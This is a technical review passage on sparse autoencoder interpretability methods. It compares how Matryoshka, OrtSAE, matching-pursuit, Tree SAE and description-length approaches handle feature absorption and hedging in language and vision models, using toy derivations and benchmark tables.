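The first test used a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, where each child could occur only with its parent. In an ordinary autoencoder with 20 latents, the parents' latents did not fire when a child was present. In the Matryoshka autoencoder they did, and the decoder directions were close to the true ones, although the small errors turned out to matter.

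Bussmann and colleagues then studied a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a general female-word latent that still fired on both names.

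On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the team trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents with five nested sizes, the smallest of which was 2,048. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | Ordinary BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The loss in reconstruction was small, and at higher L0 it hardly affected the language model's predictions when the team substituted the reconstructions for the real activations. Training took about 50 percent longer. Composition also seemed to decrease. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42 percent of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions and 55 percent in those of ordinary SAEs, so the Matryoshka latents had less in common with one another.

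The improvement did not extend to a model trained on chess games, where the board supplies known features. Matryoshka autoencoders did about as well there as other designs at an L0 of up to 150 and slightly worse above that. The team suspected that the chess model's activation vectors, with only 512 numbers, were too small for so many active latents.

Bussmann and colleagues concluded that absorption and related problems result from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental limits of sparse autoencoders. Their scores support this for absorption. But the absorption score counts cases where a latent doesn't fire or fires too weakly, so it can't detect a general latent that fires everywhere it should but has the wrong direction.

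### What a small dictionary learns on its own

The small errors in the tree experiment were of that kind. The parents' decoder directions included a small component of their children's directions, and training on every possible prefix, instead of ten random ones per batch, did not remove these errors.

David Chanin, the lead author of the absorption paper, reduced the problem to one parent and two children, with an inner dictionary of one latent and an outer one of three. The parent's latent again included some of both children, and each child's latent included a negative amount of the other child. Chanin then trained an ordinary autoencoder with a single latent on the same data, and it learned the same mixture. Matryoshka training relies on a small dictionary representing the parent cleanly, which did not happen here.

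The negative amounts follow from the mixture. If the parent's decoder direction is u + a(v₁ + v₂), then on an input u + v₁ the parent's latent contributes a(v₁ + v₂) as well as u. The first child's latent has to supply the rest of v₁ and cancel the unwanted v₂, so its decoder direction must be (1 − a)v₁ − av₂. When the parent occurs alone, neither child's latent fires, and the output wrongly includes some of both v₁ and v₂.

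#### One latent and two features

The mixture is a consequence of squared error. Suppose a single latent has the direction

d = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

in both its encoder and its decoder. It reconstructs x as (d·x)d, which leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − (d·x)². With p₁₀ for the fraction of inputs with the parent alone and p₁₁ for the fraction with both features, the average error is

p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ)

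A pure latent has θ = 0 and an error of p₁₁, because it misses v every time v occurs. Tilting it by a small angle towards v saves about 2p₁₁θ on the inputs with both features and costs about p₁₀θ² on those with the parent alone. For a small enough angle the saving is always larger, so the pure latent is never the best one. The minimum is at

tan 2θ = 2p₁₁ / p₁₀

In the toy data, p₁₀ is 0.20 and p₁₁ is 0.05, so the best angle is about 13 degrees. At that angle, the latent's v component is 0.24 times its u component, and the error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. *Feature Hedging*, which Chanin wrote with Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, reports a training run with the same frequencies. In that run, both the latent's encoder and its decoder had about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

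The sparsity weight λ does not appear in this derivation, so dropping the sparsity penalty would not remove the mixture. Raising the penalty would not help either. The child occurs only when the parent's latent is already on, so adding some of v to the encoder never makes the latent fire more often.

#### Correlation without a hierarchy

Hedging doesn't require one feature to imply the other. As before, a latent that fires at strength 1 exactly when u is present reduces squared error by including v in proportion to how often v accompanies u. The autoencoder's constant offset c lowers that amount, because it already supplies v at its frequency among inputs without u. The latent has to add only the difference:

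amount of v in the latent = P(v | u) − P(v | no u)

The toy experiments in *Feature Hedging* match this rule in sign and, where the paper reports a size, roughly in size. In each experiment, u was present on 25 percent of inputs.

| Relation | P(v given u) | P(v given no u) | Predicted amount of v | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | no v; the offset included 0.2v |
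| Child of u | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | about a quarter as much v as u |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | some v, unless the penalty was strong |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative amount of v |

A strong penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated, because the mixture then made the latent fire on some inputs that contained only v. With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both correlated features perfectly, even at the weaker penalty, so the missing latent had caused the mixture.

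The mixture may be defensible when features form a hierarchy. Suppose two child features each occur on 40 percent of the parent's inputs but never occur together. The parent's inputs then form three clusters, and a direction between them is a fair summary of all three. Such a latent can still detect the parent well, though using it to strengthen the parent would also affect the children. Shi and colleagues add that if the network has merged the features, a dictionary with the same mixture may describe the network correctly.

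### Hedging in a language model

Hedging and absorption affect the parent's latent in nearly opposite ways.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Does the child have its own latent? | yes | no |
| Parent's encoder | subtracts the child | adds some of the child |
| Parent's decoder | stays pure | adds some of the child |
| In a wider dictionary | gets worse | gets better |
| Relation between the features | hierarchy or close to it | any correlation |

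Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used the decoder's behaviour to measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B. They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million. If an old latent had included part of a feature that lacked its own latent, a new latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. For each old latent, they took the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions and measured how much of that difference lay in the space spanned by the 64 new directions. They subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions and averaged the results over all the old latents to get the "hedging degree".

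Hedging degree fell steeply as width grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. It was especially high at widths of 4,096 and below. L0 and the choice of layer had much less effect.

Some of that fall would probably happen even if hedging didn't change. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but a dictionary of 65,536 by only about 0.1%, and each new latent can be closely related to only a limited number of old ones. An average over all the old latents will therefore shrink as their number grows. The toy experiments are better evidence that narrowness causes hedging. The language-model result mainly shows that something similar happens in real dictionaries.

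In one case, the team added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to represent links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links but also for other files. This is expected if the general "rel" latent had been carrying part of a common special case.

Hedging gets worse as dictionaries get narrower, which is a problem for Matryoshka autoencoders because their inner dictionaries are narrow by design. The innermost dictionary used by Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was high.

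### Setting one error against the other

*Feature Hedging* proposes making the opposite effects of absorption and hedging on the parent's encoder cancel. A "balance Matryoshka" autoencoder multiplies the loss of each nested dictionary by a weight β. If every inner weight is zero, it is an ordinary autoencoder, which absorbs. If the inner weights are very large, the inner dictionaries train as if the rest of the autoencoder didn't exist, and they hedge.

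The toy test had one parent, present on 25 percent of inputs, and three children, each appearing with it 15 percent of the time. With a single inner latent and β = 0.25, the two errors nearly cancelled and the autoencoder's latents were almost pure.

One weight can't do this for every child. When the team changed the children's frequencies to 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's inputs, the parent's latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and absorbed slightly on the rarest, even at the best compromise of β = 0.17. This is probably because a lone parent latent would, by the rule above, mix in the children in proportions of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, whereas the sparsity penalty favours full absorption however rare the child is, so a weight that cancels the errors for one child is too strong or too weak for another. The paper suggests learning a separate weight for each latent,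 but leaves that to later work.

On Gemma 2 2B, the team trained dictionaries with five nested sizes from 128 to 32,768 and gave each inner dictionary a fixed fraction of the next one's weight. A fraction of about 0.75, which leaves the innermost dictionary with a weight of 0.32, did better than either an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka autoencoder on three tests:

- how well single latents classify text;
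- how many latents a first letter needs;
- whether switching off one class's latents leaves other classifiers intact.

The absorption score remained good. A related test, which removes a misleading cue such as gender from a classifier of professions, gave better results at higher fractions, and the team could not explain the discrepancy.

Bussmann and colleagues had tried a similar weighting, with less weight on the inner dictionaries. It lowered the language model's prediction loss to about the ordinary level but made absorption worse, and they kept equal weights. Their tests did not measure hedging, so they had less reason to accept the extra absorption.

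### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that the same kind of mixing occurs when an autoencoder has a latent for every feature but too few can be active at once. Its smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so two are active on average. One of them is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for those four features each gained a positive component of the feature they were correlated with, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative.

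Suppose u and v are both present, with strengths a and b, and the limit lets the latent for u fire but not the one for v. A pure dictionary leaves an error of b². If the first latent tilts slightly, by an amount ε, towards v, the error becomes

(b − εa)² / (1 + ε²)

which is lower by about 2abε. On all other inputs the tilt costs at most something proportional to ε². So whenever some inputs contain more features than the limit allows, the pure dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

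This proof leaves out the autoencoder's offsets and predicts more mixing than the experiments found. Because strengths are positive, it implies a positive tilt for any two features that ever occur together under these conditions, even if they are independent. In training, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The offsets probably explain the difference, as they did for the single latent, because they supply the average amount of each feature, so mixing helps only when the features are correlated.

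In the paper's worked example, the parent occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs and with its child on another 40 percent, and only one latent may fire. The pure dictionary has an average error of 0.4, and one with a tilted parent latent has 0.154. The paper compares only dictionaries whose second latent is fixed at v. If that latent can also move, the absorbed dictionary, with latents u and (u + v)/√2, has no error. As in the earlier BatchTopK experiment, a limit on active latents produces absorption without a sparsity penalty.

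Removing the sparsity reward therefore wouldn't restore purity while the L0 limit stays tight, and removing the limit would create another problem. In a larger toy model, with 50 features and 11 active on average, the autoencoder recovered every feature at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures, because when more latents can be active than are needed, the true feature directions are no longer the only way to reconstruct the data well.

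Starting too sparse was also hard to undo. When the L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, whereas an autoencoder whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

#### Reconstruction as a poor judge

Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0. In the 50-feature model at an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73 and the dictionary of true features had an error of 4.88, so this comparison would have favored the trained dictionary over the correct one.

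In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar mismatch in a much larger artificial dataset. It had 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about two thirds of the features belonged to hierarchies. Their dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, so some hedging was unavoidable. No design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders came closest, both in the directions of their latents and in when those latents fired, even though they reconstructed the data poorly.

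#### Estimating the right L0

The true L0 of a real network isn't known, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating it from how similar the latents' decoder directions are. These directions become more alike when many latents include some of the same feature. The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of them should therefore be lowest near the right L0, and in the toy models it was. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this method gives an L0 of about 200 to 250, and classifiers built from 16 latents also did best in about that range. Most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

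The estimate is rough because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. The paper recommends the measure more for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best one. The estimate also conflicts with the first-letter results of Chanin and colleagues, in which single latents were the best detectors at an L0 of 25 to 100. A classifier with 16 latents can combine several partial detectors of one concept, so it may degrade less at a high L0 than a single latent does.

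Matryoshka training has spread to large public collections. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions reduced absorption as the benefit of the Matryoshka loss. The autoencoders' target L0 values range from 10 to 150, all below the estimate for Gemma 2 2B. If that estimate carries over to the newer models, many of the collection's latents will have fewer gaps than earlier ones but will still mix correlated features.

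## Other ways to reward general concepts (2024 to 2026)

Matryoshka training protects general latents by making small inner dictionaries reconstruct the input, but these small dictionaries cause hedging. Other methods keep a single dictionary and change the angles between its decoder directions, how the encoder selects latents, or the links between latents. Another proposal is to count bits instead of active latents.

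### Pushing decoder directions apart

In the toy model, full absorption turns the child's decoder direction from v into (u + v)/√2, which raises its cosine similarity to the parent's direction u from 0 to 0.71. A latent for blue squares also has a similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square". In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) try to prevent both errors by penalizing similar decoder directions.

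The penalty squares the highest cosine similarity between each latent's direction and any other latent's direction. The average of these squares over all latents, times a constant, is added to the loss. Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents would take too long, so each training step randomly divides them into eight groups and compares directions only within each group.

A penalty of this kind limits absorption without ruling it out. If the child's latent has absorbed a small fraction δ of the parent's direction, the squared similarity is about δ². An L1 penalty falls in proportion to δ itself, so a little absorption still lowers the loss. The gain in sparsity also depends on how often the child occurs, whereas the similarity penalty does not, so the parent is best protected against rare children. (OrtSAE limits the number of active latents instead of using L1, so this is only a rough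 guide to its behaviour.)

The team trained most of its autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 70, the penalty lowered the absorption score by 65 percent and the composition score by 15 percent. The results for layer 20 at the same L0 include a comparison with Matryoshka training:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Composition score | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
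| Average similarity to nearest direction | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| Variance explained | 84.3% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| Removing misleading cues (higher is better) | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.322 |

OrtSAE loses less reconstruction accuracy than Matryoshka training but leaves considerably more absorption. The ranking was the same on Llama 3 8B, with absorption scores of 0.148 for BatchTopK, 0.022 for Matryoshka and 0.070 for OrtSAE. OrtSAE took 4 to 11 percent longer to train than BatchTopK with its penalty computed every fifth step, while Matryoshka took 15 percent longer.

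The composition result is weaker evidence than the absorption result. The composition score is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE can explain. Training with the penalty pushes these directions apart, so a meta-SAE will reconstruct them less well whether or not they have become purer. The absorption score depends on first-letter labels, which the penalty does not use.

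The reason absorption falls is less clear. The latent for "short" described earlier had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" probe, and the penalty counts only each latent's nearest neighbour. In an ordinary dictionary, that neighbour would probably be closer, such as another latent for the same word. But OrtSAE reduces the average nearest similarity to 0.112, so by the end of training the penalty may well apply to overlaps as small as the one for "short".

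Korznikov and colleagues give some examples that look like recovered parent features. An ordinary latent that fired only on "Queen" was close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles. Another, for "jaw", broke down into latents for "jaw", the mouth, and the token "aw". These examples don't show how common such cases are, because the team chose them from latents that OrtSAE directions could reproduce almost exactly.

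A penalty on similarity also relies on true features pointing in different directions. The true directions for Monday and Tuesday may be close, in which case pushing them apart would make the dictionary less faithful. Levinson's strongest penalty seemed to have this problem. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) goes further than OrtSAE and penalises the squared inner products of all pairs of directions, to try to let people intervene on one latent without disturbing others.

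The effect of the penalty also depends on which vectors it compares. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes H-SAE, a two-level design in which each general latent has its own small group of specific ones. A penalty pushes the encoder direction of each general latent to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the other general latents. This discourages duplicates, such as several latents for "dog", but it would not discourage absorption. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the parent's encoder is u − δv and the child's decoder is v + δu, where δ is the amount of absorption. Their inner product is δ − δ = 0 for any δ. The child's encoder v is also perpendicular to the parent's decoder u, so the penalty for the pair is always zero.

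### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all activations at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that selects latents in sequence:

1. Start with the whole activation vector as the remainder.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the remainder.
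3. Use that inner product as the latent's activation, and subtract its contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat until the remainder is small enough or the allowed number of steps runs out.

Each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Subtracting a chosen latent's contribution leaves a remainder perpendicular to that latent, so the next choice tends to add something new. The team wanted a dictionary in which parents are perpendicular to their children but siblings may be similar. A penalty like OrtSAE's also pushes siblings apart.

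They tested the method on a tree of 20 features like the one Bussmann and colleagues used, and varied the similarity between siblings from 0 to 0.9. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parents at every setting. Matryoshka autoencoders sometimes avoided absorption but gave siblings negative similarity, an error that hedging would explain. Matching pursuit recovered the whole tree at similarities of 0 and 0.3. At 0.9 it kept parents and children separate but no longer reproduced the similarity between siblings.

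This success is surprising because matching pursuit does not rule out absorption. Take a dictionary with the directions u and (u + v)/√2:

| Input | Inner product with u | Inner product with (u + v)/√2 | Latent chosen | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.71 | parent's | 0 |
| u + v | 1 | 1.41 | child's | 0 |

The parent's latent stays off when the child is present, and every input needs only one step. Tied weights, which prevented absorption in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, don't prevent it here, because the latents compete for each step. The absorbed dictionary reconstructs these inputs as well as the pure one does, in fewer steps.

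Two choices in the experiment favoured the pure dictionary. First, feature strengths varied, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If a parent of strength a occurs with a child of strength b, two steps with the pure dictionary leave no remainder, while the absorbed dictionary leaves a remainder unless a and b are equal. Second, training did not reward using fewer steps. The other autoencoders had to average 1.36 active latents per input, but matching pursuit could continue until the length of the remainder fell below 0.05 or it stopped finding new latents.

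Absorption should become advantageous again when the number of steps is limited. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) tested matching pursuit with such a limit on GPT-2 Small. It reconstructed the activations better than any other method tested, but did significantly worse than an ordinary TopK autoencoder on absorption and feature splitting. This is consistent with the calculation, but the evidence is weak because GPT-2 Small is far below the size at which the first-letter test is reliable, according to SAEBench.

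Results on vision models were more favourable. Costa and colleagues found that matching pursuit reconstructed activations from four models better than ordinary autoencoders did with the same number of active latents. The directions in its dictionaries were more similar to one another overall, but those it selected for the same input were less similar.

One of those models, CLIP, places pictures and captions in a shared space. Ordinary autoencoders trained on both mostly learned separate latents for pictures and text, whereas matching pursuit found many that responded to both. First-letter tests can't measure this kind of generality. The team presents the method as a way to study hierarchies and doesn't claim it is the better autoencoder overall. The method chooses the best latent at each step, which may not give the best combination, and it may work poorly for categories without a hierarchy.

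### Making the child depend on its parent

The obvious way to find parent-child pairs in a dictionary is to check whether one latent fires whenever another does. Cao and colleagues call this activation coverage:

coverage = inputs on which both latents fire / inputs on which the child's latent fires

High coverage was a poor guide to meaning, partly because some latents fire so often that they cover many others by default. One such latent fired on about 20 percent of tokens and perfectly covered many specific latents, but the team could not identify a meaning for it. Its direction was close to the direction of greatest variance in the activations.

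Other latents fire weakly on unrelated inputs. A latent for time fired strongly on words such as "today" and "morning", and it covered some more specific time latents. It also fired faintly on "Republican" and "Democrat". Coverage counts any activation above zero, so the time latent also covered the latent for those two words, as if that were a more specific time latent.

The team therefore added a reconstruction condition. They trained a linear probe to predict when the child's latent fires and took the probe's direction, d*, as the direction of the child's concept. Both decoder directions should point along it:

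score = min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent)

The politics latent scored much lower with the general time latent than the latents that are actually about time did. The new condition isn't enough on its own either, because the probe for a latent about Monday was closer to a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than to the general time latent. Coverage is still needed to rule out the prefix latent as a parent.

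The toy model gives another reason to require both reconstruction and coverage. Suppose d* points along u + v, the activation vector for "short". With pure latents, parent and child each have a similarity of 0.71 to d*, so the score is 0.71. Absorption raises the child's similarity to 1 but leaves the parent's at 0.71, so the score is still 0.71. The reconstruction condition can't detect absorption here, but coverage can, since it drops from 1 to 0.

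#### How the tree is trained

Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. It arranges latents in layers and assigns each latent in a lower layer at most one parent from a layer above. A child latent can fire only if its parent does. As in Matryoshka training, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors from the first layer alone, the first two layers, and so on.

This makes full absorption impossible within an assigned pair, because the child's latent can fire only when the parent's does. Partial absorption is still possible, since any parent activation above zero lets the child fire. The layered loss discourages this by making the upper layers reconstruct the input without the child's latent.

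Allowing each latent only one parent is a more serious restriction. "Short" starts with S and is also an adjective, but neither concept is a special case of the other, so the latent for "short" can descend from only one of them and can still absorb the other. Many of the absorbing latents that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found would not fit in a tree, because their concepts only partly overlapped with the letter feature they absorbed.

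Assigning children to parents also creates dead latents, which never fire. A child gets no training if its parent rarely fires, so the method periodically moves dead children to parents whose inputs have a high total error. Halfway through training, it releases from the tree any children that are still dead. In one four-layer test, moving dead children to new parents reduced the share of dead latents in the third layer from 8 percent to almost none. The paper still lists dead latents as the method's main drawback.

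On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 of 32 to 80, Tree SAE roughly matched Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption and feature splitting. It did slightly worse on composition but reconstructed the activations better. The absorption scores are uncertain here too because the model is small.

Tree SAE also produced many more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs. This result is encouraging but isn't independent evidence, because Tree SAE's training favors these same conditions. Some pairs in the finished tree still violated the reconstruction condition.

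### Hard and soft absorption in vision models

Each of these methods came with its own test of hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues drew up a common set of requirements and compared six kinds of autoencoder on images. Three requirements concern the concepts themselves: each latent should have a clear meaning, children should be more specific than their parents, and siblings should be related. The other four concern activations:

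- when a child's latent fires, its parent's latent fires too;
- the parent's activation is usually at least as strong as the child's;
- when a parent's latent fires, at least one of its children's usually does;
- the parent's activation tends to rise with that of its most active child.

Hard absorption violates the first of these. The team calls violations of the last "soft absorption", where the parent's latent still fires but weakens as the child's strengthens. The toy model produces both. If the parent has strength a and the child has strength b, a partly absorbed parent latent with encoder u − δv has activation a − δb. This falls as b rises until it reaches zero, where absorption becomes hard.

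The team trained autoencoders with about 6,100 latents, 64 of them active per input, on activations from CLIP, the vision model DINOv2 and Google's multimodal Gemma 4 E2B. For all designs except H-SAE, which has a built-in hierarchy, they linked two latents as parent and child if the parent fired on about 90 percent of the child's activity. This is a form of activation coverage, so Cao and colleagues' objection applies. The team removed latents with very many children, which should have dealt with the worst cases.

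Even the ordinary TopK autoencoder had a sensible hierarchy for about a third of its latents on CLIP, with specific latents beneath general ones and related latents as siblings. But the strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent. The 90 percent rule had already excluded most hard absorption, so soft absorption was a separate problem rather than just a few missed firings.

The other designs each fixed part of this:

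- Matryoshka autoencoders with nested dictionaries reduced hard absorption, but mostly learned abstract latents with no clear difference in generality between parents and children.
- Another Matryoshka design, which nests limits on the number of active latents, made parents and children fire together more often than nested dictionaries did, and it produced the deepest hierarchies. One went from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs.
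- Matching pursuit produced no hierarchy at all on CLIP, because similar latents rarely fired together. On Gemma 4 it produced at most one group.
- H-SAE guarantees that parents fire with their children, but many of its child latents had no coherent meaning. One parent represented kitchens and living rooms, and its children had no clear connection to either.

H-SAE's failure shows why enforcing the right firing pattern isn't enough. Its design guaranteed links between latents, but the linked latents weren't always concepts. A readable hierarchy can also reflect associations specific to the encoder. One hierarchy in CLIP grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under "pool", presumably because CLIP was trained on captions.

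Soft absorption persisted with every method. The average correlation between parent and child strengths was positive, but each method had a substantial number of groups with a negative correlation. Some inconsistency is reasonable, since an image can clearly show an egg without making it clear that a chicken laid it, so the team expects the requirements to hold on average and not on every image.

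Grandien and colleagues see a basic tension between sparsity and a consistent hierarchy. Under their requirements, at least two latents must be active where a sparser dictionary could use one. The design with the deepest hierarchies was trained to reconstruct each image with 64 active latents and also with larger numbers, up to all 6,144, so its loss rewarded it less for combining parent and child into one latent. The team suggests that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

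### Counting bits instead of active latents

One way to reduce this tension is to stop counting every active latent equally. A latent that usually fires when its parent does adds little information once the parent is known. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing the dictionary with the shortest description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations at a given accuracy. The message has two parts: the latent activations for every input, and the decoder, which is sent only once.

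If D is the number of latents and each activation takes B bits, a simple upper bound for one input is

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. A GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, but this comparison favors the autoencoder because its reconstruction explains only 93 percent of the variance.

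At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Its L0 would be 1, but identifying the active latent would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies B by log₂ D here instead of adding them.) Minimising description length therefore rules out the infinitely wide dictionary that minimising L0 alone would favour.

The paper tests this on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Latents in the sparsest autoencoders looked like whole digits, and those in the densest looked like small fragments. Latents in the autoencoder with the shortest description looked like pen strokes, which many digits share.

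However, the simple bound doesn't help with absorption. Absorption doesn't change the number of latents, so B + log₂ D stays fixed and minimising the bound is the same as minimising L0. A better code would use how often each latent fires and whether latents fire together.

#### A parent and child in bits

As an illustration, take a parent present on 25 percent of inputs and a child present on 5 percent, always with the parent. Leave out the strengths of the activations and the cost of the dictionary for now, so that the message has to say only which latents are on. The cheapest code for a latent that fires with probability p takes, on average,

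H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. Pure latents fire at rates of 0.25 and 0.05. After full absorption, the parent's latent fires only when the child is absent, so the rates are 0.20 and 0.05.

| Code | Pure latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent coded independently | H(0.25) + H(0.05) = 1.10 | H(0.20) + H(0.05) = 1.01 |
| Child's latent coded only when the parent's latent leaves it open | H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.20) = 0.99 | H(0.20) + 0.80 × H(0.0625) = 0.99 |

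When each latent is coded independently, absorption shortens the code by 0.09 bits per input. It would also shorten the code for any parent present on at most half of inputs. Pure latents take more bits because the code sends "no child" even when the parent's absence has already ruled the child out. Absorbed latents depend on each other much less, so the code wastes fewer bits.

The second code avoids the waste. With pure latents, it sends the parent's state first, then the child's only if the parent is present. With absorbed latents, it sends the child's state only if the parent's latent is off, because the two latents never fire together. Both take 0.99 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish the three possible cases (neither feature, the parent alone, or both).

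So the reward for absorption depends on whether the code can use the hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar comparison, using animals and birds as the example, and conclude that the hierarchical version is always shorter. But they apply the better code only to the pure latents. If the absorbed latents also get a better code, the two versions are equally long.

Because the two dictionaries tie, minimising description length can remove the reward for absorption but doesn't create one for purity. Including strengths doesn't change this in principle. If the strengths of parent and child vary independently, an accurate message needs two numbers with either dictionary, and if they are fixed, a good code needs none. A code that uses a flat 7 bits for each active latent would favour absorption again, because in this example pure latents have an L0 of 0.30 and absorbed ones 0.25.

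The case for using the hierarchy has to rest on what people need from the latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that an explanation is useful only if someone can understand its parts separately. They allow trees of latents in which a child can be active only when its parent is, because a person can still understand each tree separately. A latent for "animal" is easier to understand on its own than one for "animal, unless it is a bird".

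#### What the dictionary itself costs

Unlike absorption, composed latents usually make the dictionary larger. Suppose two properties each occur on 25 percent of inputs, and a dictionary can add a third latent for inputs with both. Adding it always lowers L0. If the properties are unrelated, however, it lengthens the description from 1.62 to 1.73 bits under independent coding. It shortens the description only when both properties occur together on about 13 percent of inputs or more, so that each accompanies the other at least roughly half the time. Description length therefore favors composed latents in fewer cases than L0 does, even without counting the larger dictionary.

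For the coloured shapes, coding each latent independently still favours composed latents. With three equally common colours and three equally common shapes, six pure latents take 5.51 bits per input and nine pair latents take 4.53. A code that assumes exactly one colour and one shape per input needs log₂ 3 bits for each, or 3.17 in total, the same as naming one of the nine pairs.

Here the size of the dictionary can break the tie. In a network with 768-number activation vectors, one decoder direction takes 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number. Nine pair latents take 18,432 more bits than six pure ones, so the pure dictionary has the shorter total description. With ten colours and ten shapes, the pure dictionary has 80 fewer directions. Absorption adds no directions, so dictionary size can't break the tie in that case.

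This advantage is small if the code treats latents independently. In the three-by-three case, pair latents then save nearly one bit per input, which offsets the bits needed to describe the extra directions after about 19,000 inputs. Autoencoders train on hundreds of millions of inputs. Because the decoder is described only once, the length of its description matters less as the data grows, except for very rare combinations.

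Identifying each latent also takes slightly more bits in a wider dictionary. In the GPT-2 example, one more latent adds about 0.004 bits per token under the simple bound, while replacing two active latents with one saves about 22 bits each time. A composed latent would therefore save more bits than it adds if it fired more than once in about 5,800 tokens. The average latent in that dictionary fires once in 385 tokens, so many common combinations would still meet this threshold.

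Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose among autoencoders already trained in the ordinary way. This can help select a better width or L0, but it can't recover a general latent that every candidate has absorbed. They suggest adding code length to the training loss as future work. Judging by the calculations above, such a loss would also need a code that can use the hierarchy, because independent coding would still reward absorption.

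## What the sparsest dictionary can and cannot contain (2025 to 2026)

The methods above change the objective or the architecture to protect general latents. Dorrell (2026) instead studies the plain L1 objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives a test that every optimal dictionary must pass under this objective, without assuming anything about how the data arose. A dictionary with pure latents for both a parent and its child always fails this test.

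The test concerns an idealised form of L1 dictionary learning. Like a standard autoencoder, it has decoder directions of length 1 and an offset, but it has no encoder. Each input gets the non-negative activations that minimise the loss. If the decoder directions are perpendicular, a one-layer encoder can compute these activations exactly, but in general it can only approximate them.

### A test for every latent

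When one latent is off, the others must still vary by a minimum amount, which depends on the angles between the decoder directions.

The formula compares each latent with its own average. Let rⱼ be the activation of latent j on an input, divided by its average activation over all inputs, and let θᵢⱼ be the angle between the directions of latents i and j. Then for every latent i,

(1 − cos θᵢ₁, …, 1 − cos θᵢₙ) ∈ conv { (r₁, …, rₙ) on inputs where latent i is off }

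Here conv stands for the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the listed points.

With only two latents, A and B, the hull is the interval between the lowest and highest values:

lowest r_B ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ highest r_B, over inputs where A is off

The same must hold with A and B exchanged. The middle term is a rescaled cosine, equal to 0 when the directions are identical, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. It must lie in the range that one latent covers while the other is off.

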